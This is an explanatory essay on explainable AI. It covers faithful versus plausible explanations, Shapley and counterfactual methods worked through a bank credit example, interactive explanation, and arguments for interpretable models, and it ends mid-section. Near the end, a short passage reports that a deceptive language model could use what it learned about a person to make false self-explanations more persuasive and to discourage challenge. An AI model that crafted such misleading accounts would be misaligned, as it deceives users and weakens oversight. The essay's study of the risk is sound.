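# Should AI explanations be treated as fallible and open to questioning?

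## What an AI explanation is and how it can be wrong

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The term dates back about half a century, to rule-based "expert systems", and machine learning revived it by producing models too complex for anyone to follow step by step. An AI explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output, such as why a bank's model turned down an application or why a diagnostic tool flagged a scan. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people affected by automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved".

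An AI explanation can be incomplete, mistaken or easy to misread. Researchers disagree about what designers should tell users, and let them do, when an explanation may be wrong. Some say users should be able to question, test and correct it. Others want developers to establish that an explanation is accurate before anyone sees it. A third group would rather give users evidence they can check. These groups disagree partly because "wrong" covers several faults with different remedies.

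### Attributions, counterfactuals and self-explanations

To explain an AI's output, developers can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, or keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Liao and Varshney observe that developers often keep the complex model because it performs better on their data, takes less manual work or comes ready-made. Most post-hoc methods approximate the model, so their explanations can be wrong.

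The most familiar post-hoc explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. LIME, a popular method, makes slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions. SHAP, another popular method, calculates attributions using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

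A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input would have changed the output. The aim is usually to find the smallest such change. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan might learn that the same application would have succeeded with a lower credit card balance.

Large language models have introduced a new kind of explanation, the self-explanation, which is text a model generates to explain its own answer. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other, so nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

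These forms answer different questions. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications, collected more than 50 questions that users ask, and sorted them into nine categories. Liao and Varshney match feature attributions to the question "why this prediction?" and counterfactuals to "how do I get a different one?". Neither form contains the information needed for some categories, such as how well the system performs and what data it was trained on.

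### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people of the model's prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

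Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. Yet none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer, because they are chosen at random. So an explanation that users approve of, or that helps them make better decisions, may still misrepresent how the model works.

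How much a wrong explanation matters depends on what people do with it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard. They write that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case for that judge.

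They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that people can absorb leaves things out, so a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out nearly all explanations.

### Where the human-centered approach came from

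Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) is research that judges explanations by what particular people can understand and do with them. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) introduced it in *Human-centered Explainable AI* with the question "explainable to whom?". They argued that the engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different explanations, and that a field that studied only algorithms would miss this.

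Ehsan and Riedl's case study used the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Sixty people played the game and explained each move aloud, producing more than 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons. A neural network of the type used for machine translation then learned to turn a game-playing AI agent's situation and move into a sentence that a player might say, which the researchers called a rationale. They built two versions of the generator. One used only the part of the screen that the agent used, and the other used the whole screen, including information that played no part in the agent's choice. Where the context allowed it, participants preferred the more detailed rationales, the kind that the whole-screen version aimed to produce.

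Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making in exchange for speed and accessibility. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a text generator trained on human explanations is built for plausibility, with no guarantee of faithfulness. This does little harm in a game, but it shows that asking what people want from an explanation, the founding idea of HCXAI, can draw attention away from whether the explanation is true.

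### A refused credit limit

Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. For example, suppose a bank's model raises a customer's credit limit only if utilisation (the share of the existing limit already in use) is low and there is no recent late payment. The model outputs 1 for an increase and 0 for a refusal. An applicant fails both tests and gets 0.

To compute Shapley values, the analyst treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. Each feature's value is the average change in the output when that feature joins, taken over every order in which the features could join. The analyst also has to decide what the output is before a feature has joined. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a version called Baseline Shapley, in which a feature that has not yet joined keeps its value from a comparison case,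 the baseline. In symbols, the payoff of a set of features S is

v(S) = f(x_S ; x′_{N∖S}),

where f is the model, N the set of all features, x the applicant and x′ the baseline. Features in S take the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's.

Let the baseline be a customer who passes both tests. With no features switched to the applicant's values, the output is 1. Switching utilisation alone makes it 0, switching the payment record alone makes it 0, and switching both leaves it at 0. Two features can join in two orders:

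| Order of switching | Change due to utilisation | Change due to late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first, then late payment | −1 (from 1 to 0) | 0 (stays at 0) |
| Late payment first, then utilisation | 0 (stays at 0) | −1 (from 1 to 0) |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each feature gets −0.5, and the two values add up to −1, the difference between the baseline customer's increase and the applicant's refusal. The arithmetic is correct, and the even split is fair in that the rule treats both tests alike.

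The model's output changes only if the applicant fixes both problems. Paying down the card lowers utilisation, but with a late payment on record the model still outputs 0. An applicant who reads that each problem accounts for half of the result could wrongly conclude that paying down the card would get them halfway to approval.

The trouble is that other rules yield exactly the same attribution. Keep the applicant and the baseline, and change only the rule:

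| Rule | Attribution to each feature | Output after the applicant fixes one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests are required | −0.5 | 0 |
| Each test passed adds half a point | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either test is enough | −0.5 | 1 |

The applicant's reading is correct under the half-point rule, too optimistic under the bank's actual rule, and too pessimistic under the rule that passing either test is enough. The reader cannot tell from the two numbers which rule the bank uses.

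*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) identifies the reason: the effect of changing one input for a particular person is only one of the contributions that the formula averages. Our applicant wants to know what happens if utilisation improves while the late payment stays on record, which corresponds to the order in which utilisation joins last. Under the bank's rule that contribution is 0, but averaging it with the −1 from the other order hides it.

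The sign of an attribution can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input and the formula f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies across the population around an average of 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, the highest score the model can give. The population's average score is 0, so the attribution for x is +2. Any move away from x = 1 would lower this person's score, even though a large positive attribution on an above-average input looks like a reason to raise the input further.

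The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the refused applicant is compared with a customer who has low utilisation but also a late payment, and was therefore refused too, both attributions become 0 because there is no difference in outcome to divide. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this dependence as useful flexibility, since a bank could pick a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that the explanation includes only things the applicant can change. They concede that it also burdens the reader, who has to know which baseline was used.

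A counterfactual explanation would have been more useful to this applicant. It would have shown that the limit would have gone up with both low utilisation and a clean payment record, but not how much each feature weighed in the refusal, which someone auditing the model might want to know.

### Four failures

The applicant's mistake is one of four faults that people tend to lump together when they call an explanation wrong.

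An explanation may be unfaithful to the model. If the bank's letter gives the applicant's income as the reason, and the rule never uses income, the letter is false however reasonable it sounds. Self-explanations are especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that research on language models at the time overemphasised plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones. *LExT* (2025) scored several models on medical questions and found that some, especially BioMistral, gave highly plausible explanations that did poorly on faithfulness. Explanations with a mathematical basis can also mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) claims that even exactly computed Shapley values can assign importance to features irrelevant to the prediction.

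An explanation may be faithful and still lack what the user wants to know. An applicant who asks how to get the increase receives two attributions, which contain no advice. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that Shapley values do not generally suggest how someone could change their features to change the prediction. Calculating the same numbers more accurately would not help, because the method does not fit the question.

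An explanation may be faithful to a model that is itself wrong about the world. Perhaps the applicant's utilisation was high for one month because of a house move, and they would have repaid without trouble. The letter then describes the bank's rule correctly, but the rule has overestimated the risk. Such errors are common. The credit model built for the study of explanations in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) was right 73% of the time, and a faithful explanation of any of its wrong predictions would describe how the model arrived at the mistake. Such an explanation can be valuable because someone who knows the domain may recognise a bad reason that a more flattering explanation would have hidden.

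Finally, an explanation may be sound but misread, like the −0.5. Every explanation has a scope, the set of conclusions it can support, which is seldom obvious from the explanation itself. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when it leaves out details of how it was constructed that people need to read it correctly. In their interviews, four of nine lay participants took attributions as evidence of what would happen if a feature changed. Misreading often starts when people want advice, find none in the explanation, and infer some from the numbers they have.

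*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) classifies many of the same failures by where they originate. On its account, an explanation succeeds only when the model's prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. When the failure is on the system's side, the explanation is either misleading or contradictory. Misleading explanations include unfaithful ones and those that accompany an incorrect prediction. Explanations are contradictory when parts of a single explanation conflict, when one method gives different explanations for similar cases, or when two methods disagree about the same case even though each is faithful by its own definition.

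On the user's side, Bove and colleagues distinguish mismatches, counterintuitive explanations and biased inferences. A mismatch is an explanation whose form doesn't suit the user's question. For example, doctors at a design workshop for a diagnostic tool said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the attributions offered. A counterintuitive explanation conflicts with what an expert already knows. The conflict can be useful when it exposes a fault in the model, but at other times it leads the expert to doubt an accurate prediction. Biased inferences are misreadings caused by habits of mind, such as giving more weight to bad news than to equally strong good news.

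The typology is useful for diagnosis, but two of its categories are too coarse for deciding what to do next. It groups unfaithful explanations with incorrect predictions, although the first call for a better explanation method and the second for a better model. It also lists misreadings under the user, which makes them sound like the user's fault. Xuan and colleagues argue that misunderstanding arises between the explanation and the user, when the user fills in what the explanation has omitted. The credit example supports their view, because the applicant made a sensible guess from two numbers that fit three different rules, and reading more carefully would not have shown which rule applied.

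### Exploring, asking and correcting

A static explanation is given once and does not change in response to the user, whereas an interactive one lets the user do something further with it. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications on interfaces that present explanations. Three of the forms of interaction they describe are directly relevant to explanations that may be wrong.

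Exploring means changing the inputs, or looking inside the model, and watching what happens. Chromik and Butz call this an inspection dialogue. In one of their examples, people used an interface to adjust the details of university applicants and see how an admissions model responded. The interface improved their comprehension but took them more time. Our applicant could use such an interface to lower utilisation, see the output stay at 0, and learn within seconds that this change alone is not enough.

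Asking means putting a question in ordinary language, which Chromik and Butz call a natural dialogue. The applicant could ask whether paying down their card would be enough, and a good reply would be no, with the reason. If the system runs the model again with the new utilisation figure, the reply is based on the model's behaviour, but if a language model composes the answer on its own, the reply is another self-explanation that may not be faithful.

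Correcting an AI system changes it, which neither kind of dialogue does. Chromik and Butz call this "interaction as control", in which the user learns something from the explanation, adjusts the model or its data, and sees the effect. In one system from their review, designed for criminal justice, designers and end users could change a model's decision thresholds to fit their own views of fairness. Few banks would let an applicant change a lending rule this way, so most affected people would have to report the problem to somebody with the authority to act on it.

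"Revising an explanation" can therefore mean changing any of three things, which correspond to the three conditions for success in Bove and colleagues' account. Designers can change the explanation, by replacing an unfaithful one or adding a counterfactual where an attribution didn't answer the question. They can change the model, when a faithful explanation has revealed a bad rule. Or the user's understanding can change while the explanation and the model stay the same, which is all the applicant with the −0.5 needed.

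Confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model, or with the soundness of the decision, leads people to fix the wrong thing. If a bank rewrites its refusal letters until customers find them clear, the letters become more plausible, but a flawed lending rule will go on refusing the same people. An unfaithful explanation can also misdirect attempts to correct the model. Suppose an employee reads that income caused a refusal and tells the developers to give income less weight. If a different rule caused the refusal, the employee is trying to fix a fault the model never had, and that rule stays in place.

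## The case for explanations that can be questioned and revised

The credit applicant misread two correct numbers, and more careful arithmetic would not have helped. Supporters of interactive explanation think this situation is normal. They expect explanations to be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and they want users to be able to find out where. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any explanation that a person can absorb selects some facts and simplifies others.
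2. Whether a simplification does harm depends on what the person wants to know.
3. Nobody can fully know that in advance. It comes out as the person asks, objects and asks again.
4. The best way to manage errors in explanations is therefore to let people probe and correct them.

The steps come from different fields, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Why every explanation leaves something out

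In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a very large number, and this usually works. For example, the causes of a ball coming to rest go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why it stops bouncing.

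A linear approximation, the kind of explanation LIME fits, also has too few adjustable numbers to reproduce a complex model, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. If each of n features can be on or off, the model can give a different output for each of 2ⁿ combinations, but a linear function has only n + 1 numbers to adjust, a weight for each feature plus a constant. With ten features, that means 11 numbers for 1,024 combinations.

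The bank's rule is small enough to show the cost. Let u be 1 if the applicant passes the utilisation test and 0 if not, and let p do the same for the payment record. A linear approximation has the form

g(u, p) = a + b·u + c·p.

An applicant who fails both tests gets 0 from the bank, so a must be 0. An applicant who passes only one test also gets 0, so b and c must be 0. But then g gives 0 to an applicant who passes both tests, while the bank gives 1. No choice of a, b and c matches all four cases, so whoever builds the approximation has to choose which cases to get right.

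Existing methods choose differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe DeepLIFT, another attribution method, as fitting only the single changes closest to the case in question, while SHAP averages over all the single changes. They add that neither choice is better in advance. Here is what each would imply for our applicant, who currently fails both tests:

| What the applicant fixes | Bank's rule | Nearest single changes | Average of all single changes |
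|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late payment only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utilisation only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An applicant who wants to know whether fixing one problem will help should get the version based on the nearest changes. That version would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether an increase is possible at all, because it gives 0 even when both problems are gone. The averaged version answers the second applicant's question correctly but the first applicant's incorrectly.

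### The question decides which omissions matter

Philosophers and psychologists have a general explanation for this. Miller reports that when people ask why something happened, they nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. His example is an imaginary system that identifies insects and spiders. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, "it has eight legs" is a good answer, because beetles have six. But the number of legs doesn't explain why another picture shows a bee and not a fly, since both have six. A good answer to that question would mention the bee's sting and its extra pair of wings.

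Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that questions about why one thing happened instead of another are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. The explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, so an answer can be complete for that question even if nobody knows everything that contributed to the result.

The explanation a person needs depends on their purpose as well as the comparison they have in mind. Liao and Varshney note that someone diagnosing a fault may need a chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict what a model will do next may manage with an approximate rule. They also compare approximation to translation, because if a person cannot follow the model's own terms, an explanation has to use different ones, and something will be lost. They still hold developers responsible for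 understanding and communicating what is lost.

These two steps of the argument seem secure. The algebra alone establishes that simple explanations of complicated models must leave things out, and the table shows that the same omission can be harmless for one question and serious for another. But neither point shows that explanations must involve dialogue. A designer could accept both, find out what users usually ask, and write a good fixed answer to each question.

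### Finding out what the person wants to know

The usual reply is that people's questions change as they learn. *What is Missing in XAI So Far?* (Schmid and Wrede, 2022) summarises a framework by Rohlfing and colleagues in which the explainer and the listener "co-construct" an explanation. The explainer watches for signs of whether the listener has understood and adjusts the explanation, offering help where the listener has difficulty. On this view, tailoring an explanation to a type of user beforehand is not enough, because what a person understands changes at every step.

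Schmid and Wrede find support for this in research on teaching. The ICAP model of learning ranks pupils' activities by how much they should learn from them. Arguing a position with a teacher or another pupil ranks highest, followed by explaining the material to oneself, repeating it, and reading or listening attentively. They report that many laboratory and classroom studies support the model's basic assumptions. However, the lessons in this research teach scientific explanations, and a pupil studying for a course has more time and motivation than someone reading a letter from the bank.

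Mathur and Desai (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Explanations as Dialogues* that the unit of explanation in a conversation is the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined it, and that researchers should study and evaluate that sequence. In one of their scenarios, a student called Kimi makes the same kind of algebra mistake three times. Each time, an AI tutor correctly tells her to subtract 3 from both sides, then divide by 2, but her problem is that she misreads which term to isolate first. Each explanation would pass if checked separately, but together they fail, because her second and third mistakes were evidence that the explanation had missed the problem.

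Mathur and Desai call their paper a provocation, and its scenarios are composites based on earlier research. Kimi's case is a good argument for evaluating sequences, but it isn't evidence that a more responsive tutor would have cleared up her confusion.

There is better evidence that people want dialogue. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who already used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers working with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue without prompting, and 25 wanted it. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Seventeen wanted the system to choose which explanation method to run so they wouldn't have to name one.

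These professionals may not benefit from the dialogue they want, and a refused borrower may have different needs. Twenty-four of the 26 interviewees disliked being unable to tell how accurate an explanation was, and one of them said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Asking more questions won't satisfy that person if the answers are just as uncertain. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore include reliable statements of confidence among their principles for interactive explanations.

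The claim that only an exchange can reveal what a person needs is probably too strong. Schmid and Wrede cite research which found that human tutors knew the typical misunderstandings of their subject but showed surprisingly little sign of working out what a particular pupil had misunderstood. If experienced tutors rely on a stock of common mistakes, designers can too. Interviews by Xuan and colleagues showed that our applicant's mistake is a common one. One extra sentence in the bank's letter, saying that fixing only one of the two problems will not change the result, would have prevented it.

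In the stronger version of the argument, users steer the explanation themselves. Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that designers then no longer have to model what is in each user's head beforehand. Designers don't need to predict the applicant's next question if the system can answer whatever the applicant asks.

### "What if I only clear the late payment?"

Suppose the applicant reads that each problem accounts for −0.5 and asks what would happen if they cleared only the late payment. The system reruns the bank's model with a clean payment record and the old utilisation figure. The output is 0, so the bank would still reject the application.

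Three different rules were consistent with the attributions of −0.5 for each feature, but only the rule that requires passing both tests is also consistent with this output of 0. The applicant can then ask whether fixing both problems would work, and learn that it would.

Sokol and Flach built such a system, Glass-Box, for a model that predicts whether a person has good or bad credit. Users could speak or type their questions. "Why?" produced the shortest counterfactual explanation. "Why despite?" produced one that kept a chosen feature unchanged, and "Why given?" produced one that had to change it. Users could also make up a case and ask "What if?". Our applicant might ask how to get a higher limit without changing utilisation. There is no way to do that, and learning this would be as useful as the counterfactual itself.

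These answers are trustworthy because they come from the model itself. Glass-Box used a decision tree to make its predictions and took its explanations from the same tree, so they were always true to the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly note that a developer can answer a counterfactual question about a model too complicated to read by running it on the altered case and reporting exactly what it does. The answers become unreliable if the system takes them from an approximation instead. If it used the averaged version in the table to answer the applicant's question, it would reply 0.5, which confirms the original misreading.

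Sokol and Flach showed Glass-Box to six experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival, and collected informal comments. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations gave them the information they wanted when the default one had not. All the participants had volunteered after showing an interest in the device, so this is weak evidence of how other people would respond to it. Users tended to assume that an explanation of one person's case also applied to similar people, although Sokol and Flach had told them beforehand that it might not. Their most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the system, or persuade it that a decision was wrong and the explanation missed the complexity of someone's case.

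That worry reveals a gap in the argument that questioning lets people correct errors as well as look for them. The applicant whose utilisation was high for one month because of a house move can question the system until they know the bank's rule perfectly, and still have no way to tell anyone that it misjudged them. They need contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Mittelstadt and colleagues think explanations should support this by letting people debate whether a decision was justified as well as how the model reached it. A question-and-answer system cannot provide contestability unless someone at the bank has to consider applicants' objections.

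The argument also depends on people asking the right question. An applicant who is confident that paying down the card gets them halfway to approval has no reason to check. Psychologists have found that people often don't realize they haven't understood an explanation, and call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Only experiments with users can show how often this keeps a dialogue from correcting a misunderstanding.

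Answering every question also poses a risk to the bank. Sokol and Flach point out that a reply such as "had you been older than 25" reveals the exact threshold in the model. With enough questions, someone could reconstruct the whole decision tree, then copy it or game it. They suggest limiting the number of questions from users the operator doesn't trust, or giving vaguer answers such as "slightly older". Vaguer answers are also less useful to honest applicants.

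### False in detail and still useful

Some critics reject approximate explanations altogether. LIME, for example, fits a simple model that works differently from the complex one it is meant to explain. The critics say the result is a rationalisation, a plausible but inaccurate account of the process, and that questioning it will only produce more rationalisation.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, draws on the philosophy of science to answer this objection. Scientific models often contain idealisations, features that misrepresent the thing being modelled. Philosophers who study understanding broadly agree that people can learn a great deal from such models. Fleisher argues that LIME and similar methods work in much the same way, so an explanation doesn't have to match the original model perfectly, or share its algorithm, to help people understand that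 model.

Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot meet philosophers' traditional requirement that an explanation be true. He proposes making understanding the goal instead, and asking which methods help particular people achieve it. He concludes that approximate models are the best way to understand a machine-learning model as a whole. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds to the charge that explanations of black-box models must be wrong by observing that science has not historically demanded strict truth.

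The comparison with science is fair, provided people know where an explanation stops being reliable. Engineers use Newton's physics, although it is false, because they know it stops working at very large or very small scales when they need high precision. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match reality, those known not to match, and those whose status is unknown. They argue that nobody can safely rely on an approximation without knowing which of its properties belong in each group. At worst, they write, a person who doesn't understand its limits will be misled.

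In the credit example, the two attributions give the correct effect for fixing both problems together but the wrong effect for fixing either one alone. An analyst at the bank could work this out, but the applicant doesn't know which of these effects are right. Users are usually in the applicant's position, even when they aren't lay people. Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who all used these methods at work. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method.

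Newton's laws are the same for everyone and generations of scientists have tested them, whereas LIME fits a new approximation for each case, so a user may see one that nobody has tested. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), most simplified models in current use lack rigorous assurances that they explain the original. Sullivan defines idealisations as intentional distortions, which would exclude a distortion that nobody chose or noticed. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract that makes the same case as Fleisher's article, qualifies it with "when things go well". Idealisation can therefore justify using approximations in general without showing that any particular one is sound.

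Asking questions partly meets the condition. Each time the applicant tries a change on the real model, they learn whether the approximation holds for that change, but not whether it holds for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If told that it has three wings, they will assume that it lost one, but if told that it has two, they may decide that it is a fly. A user who tried the smaller change and saw no effect would be wrong to assume that the larger one would have none either.

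### Accounts made without looking inside the model

Most people use large language models through services that don't reveal the model's internal workings, and would learn little from those workings if they could see them. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanations made without access to the model can still guide action. They base this on their earlier work on rationale generation, the method behind the *Frogger* explanations. Its premise was that nobody needs to know how a black box works if they can learn to give useful advice about it from its inputs and outputs. They compare this to conversation, in which people can put their thoughts into words without knowing what their neurons are doing.

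The credit example partly supports them. The system answered the applicant's question by running the model again, without examining its internal workings, and the answer was reliable because it reported what the model had done. The *Frogger* rationales had a weaker basis. They imitated what human players said in similar situations, so they would be useful advice only as long as the agent behaved as a person with those reasons would. The generator would have kept giving human reasons even if the agent had started playing for different ones.

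Ehsan and Riedl's suggestion for language models is closer to the credit example. They propose splitting a question into smaller related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, the user has grounds to distrust its main answer. They describe asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It invented the authors' names, which they spotted at once. It also added a third dimension to the paper's two-part framework, which one of them nearly missed. Asking who wrote the paper would have been a quick way to test the whole summary. A user who saw the wrong names would have known what to do next, even without learning why the model made the mistake.

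They also recommend showing users what other people did with the system's advice. In their example, a salesman sees an AI tool's recommended price and the main factors behind it, offers that price to a client, and loses the sale. He might have acted differently had he known that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation. Another of their proposals, seamful design, would show users where a system's assumptions don't fit the setting where they use it.

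In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal, "agentic interpretability", in which a language model actively helps to explain itself. Over several turns of conversation, the model builds up a picture of what the user understands and uses it to help the user understand the model better. This resembles the co-constructed explanation that Rohlfing and colleagues describe, with the AI system as the teacher.

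Such a conversation can be convincing without being faithful. Mathur and Desai describe a man called David who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it favoured family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child and enjoying the outdoors. David is pleased and asks nothing more. But he can't tell whether his preferences influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to construct a plausible reason. Mathur and Desai acknowledge that drawing on the conversation like this may create an unwarranted sense of coherence and encourage too much trust. Further questions might not help David either, since the assistant could answer each one in the same way.

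Mittelstadt and colleagues raise the possibility that a person giving an explanation might deliberately choose the one that best discourages a challenge, in order to win trust or avoid a complaint. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may trade completeness for interaction, and that this makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work on models that might be deceptive. The approach depends on the model's cooperation, and a deceptive model could use what it had learned about a person to make a false account more persuasive.

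## The case for accuracy before anything is shown

Cases like David's travel assistant lead some researchers to conclude that dialogue comes too late. They want developers to establish that an explanation is accurate before anyone sees it, and to use a different model if they can't.

### When the explanation is a second model

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known statement of this view. She criticizes post-hoc explanations that imitate a complex model, or "black box", with a simpler one. If the simple model reproduced everything the black box computed, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. A simple model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and a person reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes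 that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The bank, unlike the applicant, can run both models on each case and withhold the explanation whenever the outputs differ. But two models can also give the same output for different reasons, which Rudin considers a more important problem. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a simple model could match most of the predictions with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. A judge who read this rule would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. ProPublica built its own linear model of the scores, found that race helped to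 predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

The same thing could happen at our bank. If most customers with high utilisation or a late payment also have low incomes, the explanation "refused because of low income" would match most refusals even though the rule never uses income, so comparing outputs would not expose the error.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would use a model that people can read, without a separate explanation model. Her example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, but the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida.

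A short model also leaves less room for typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one. A judge can also see that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and take it into account separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as a credit record. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She grants that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies would lose the income they get from keeping models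 secret.

Her evidence is much weaker outside such tables. She argues that developers can build some interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, but nobody has a readable model that summarises documents as well as a large language model. Her policy proposals allow for this. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either could change how a bank lends, but neither would help people judge an explanation when no readable model can do the job.

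### What counts as accurate

A model that looks readable still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, the part of a language network that weights some words more than others. Researchers treated these weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. Rudin suggests that models for complex domains could reason from similar past cases, and some image classifiers do this by comparing a picture with stored examples called prototypes. According to *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), these classifiers' explanations can mislead by omitting relevant prototypes.

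Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with ones people have written for the same task, because those show how people think the model should reason.

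Such comparisons are still common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular of 12 criteria. The paper argues that choosing methods this way does harm even if they are all reasonably faithful, because every model makes some mistakes and a method chosen for its convincing explanations will explain those mistakes convincingly too. It also describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased the trust of 47 law students in an unfair model for bail decisions. Only experiments can show how often users catch wrong explanations themselves.

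The alternative is to test explanations against the model's behaviour. In an erasure test, researchers remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. But this test can fail too. Suppose the bank erases our applicant's high utilisation by replacing it with a passing value. The output stays at 0 because of the late payment. If the bank erases only the late payment, the output stays at 0 because of the high utilisation. Judged by this test, neither feature matters, although together they fully determine the refusal.

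Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that researchers rarely state. One is that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Rudin's recidivism example depends on the opposite assumption. People who make accuracy a precondition therefore don't agree on what to measure, which weakens their case. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. That standard is easier to meet, but someone still has to choose the test and the threshold.

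### Reasons that guarantee the output

Logic offers a stricter standard. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys methods that look for a set of features which guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. He calls such a set an abductive explanation, and others call it a sufficient reason. With f as the model, N as the set of all features and x as the applicant, a set of features S is a sufficient reason if

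f(x_S ; z_{N∖S}) = f(x) for every possible case z.

Features in S keep the applicant's values, and the other features can take any values. The reason is minimal if dropping any feature from S breaks the guarantee.

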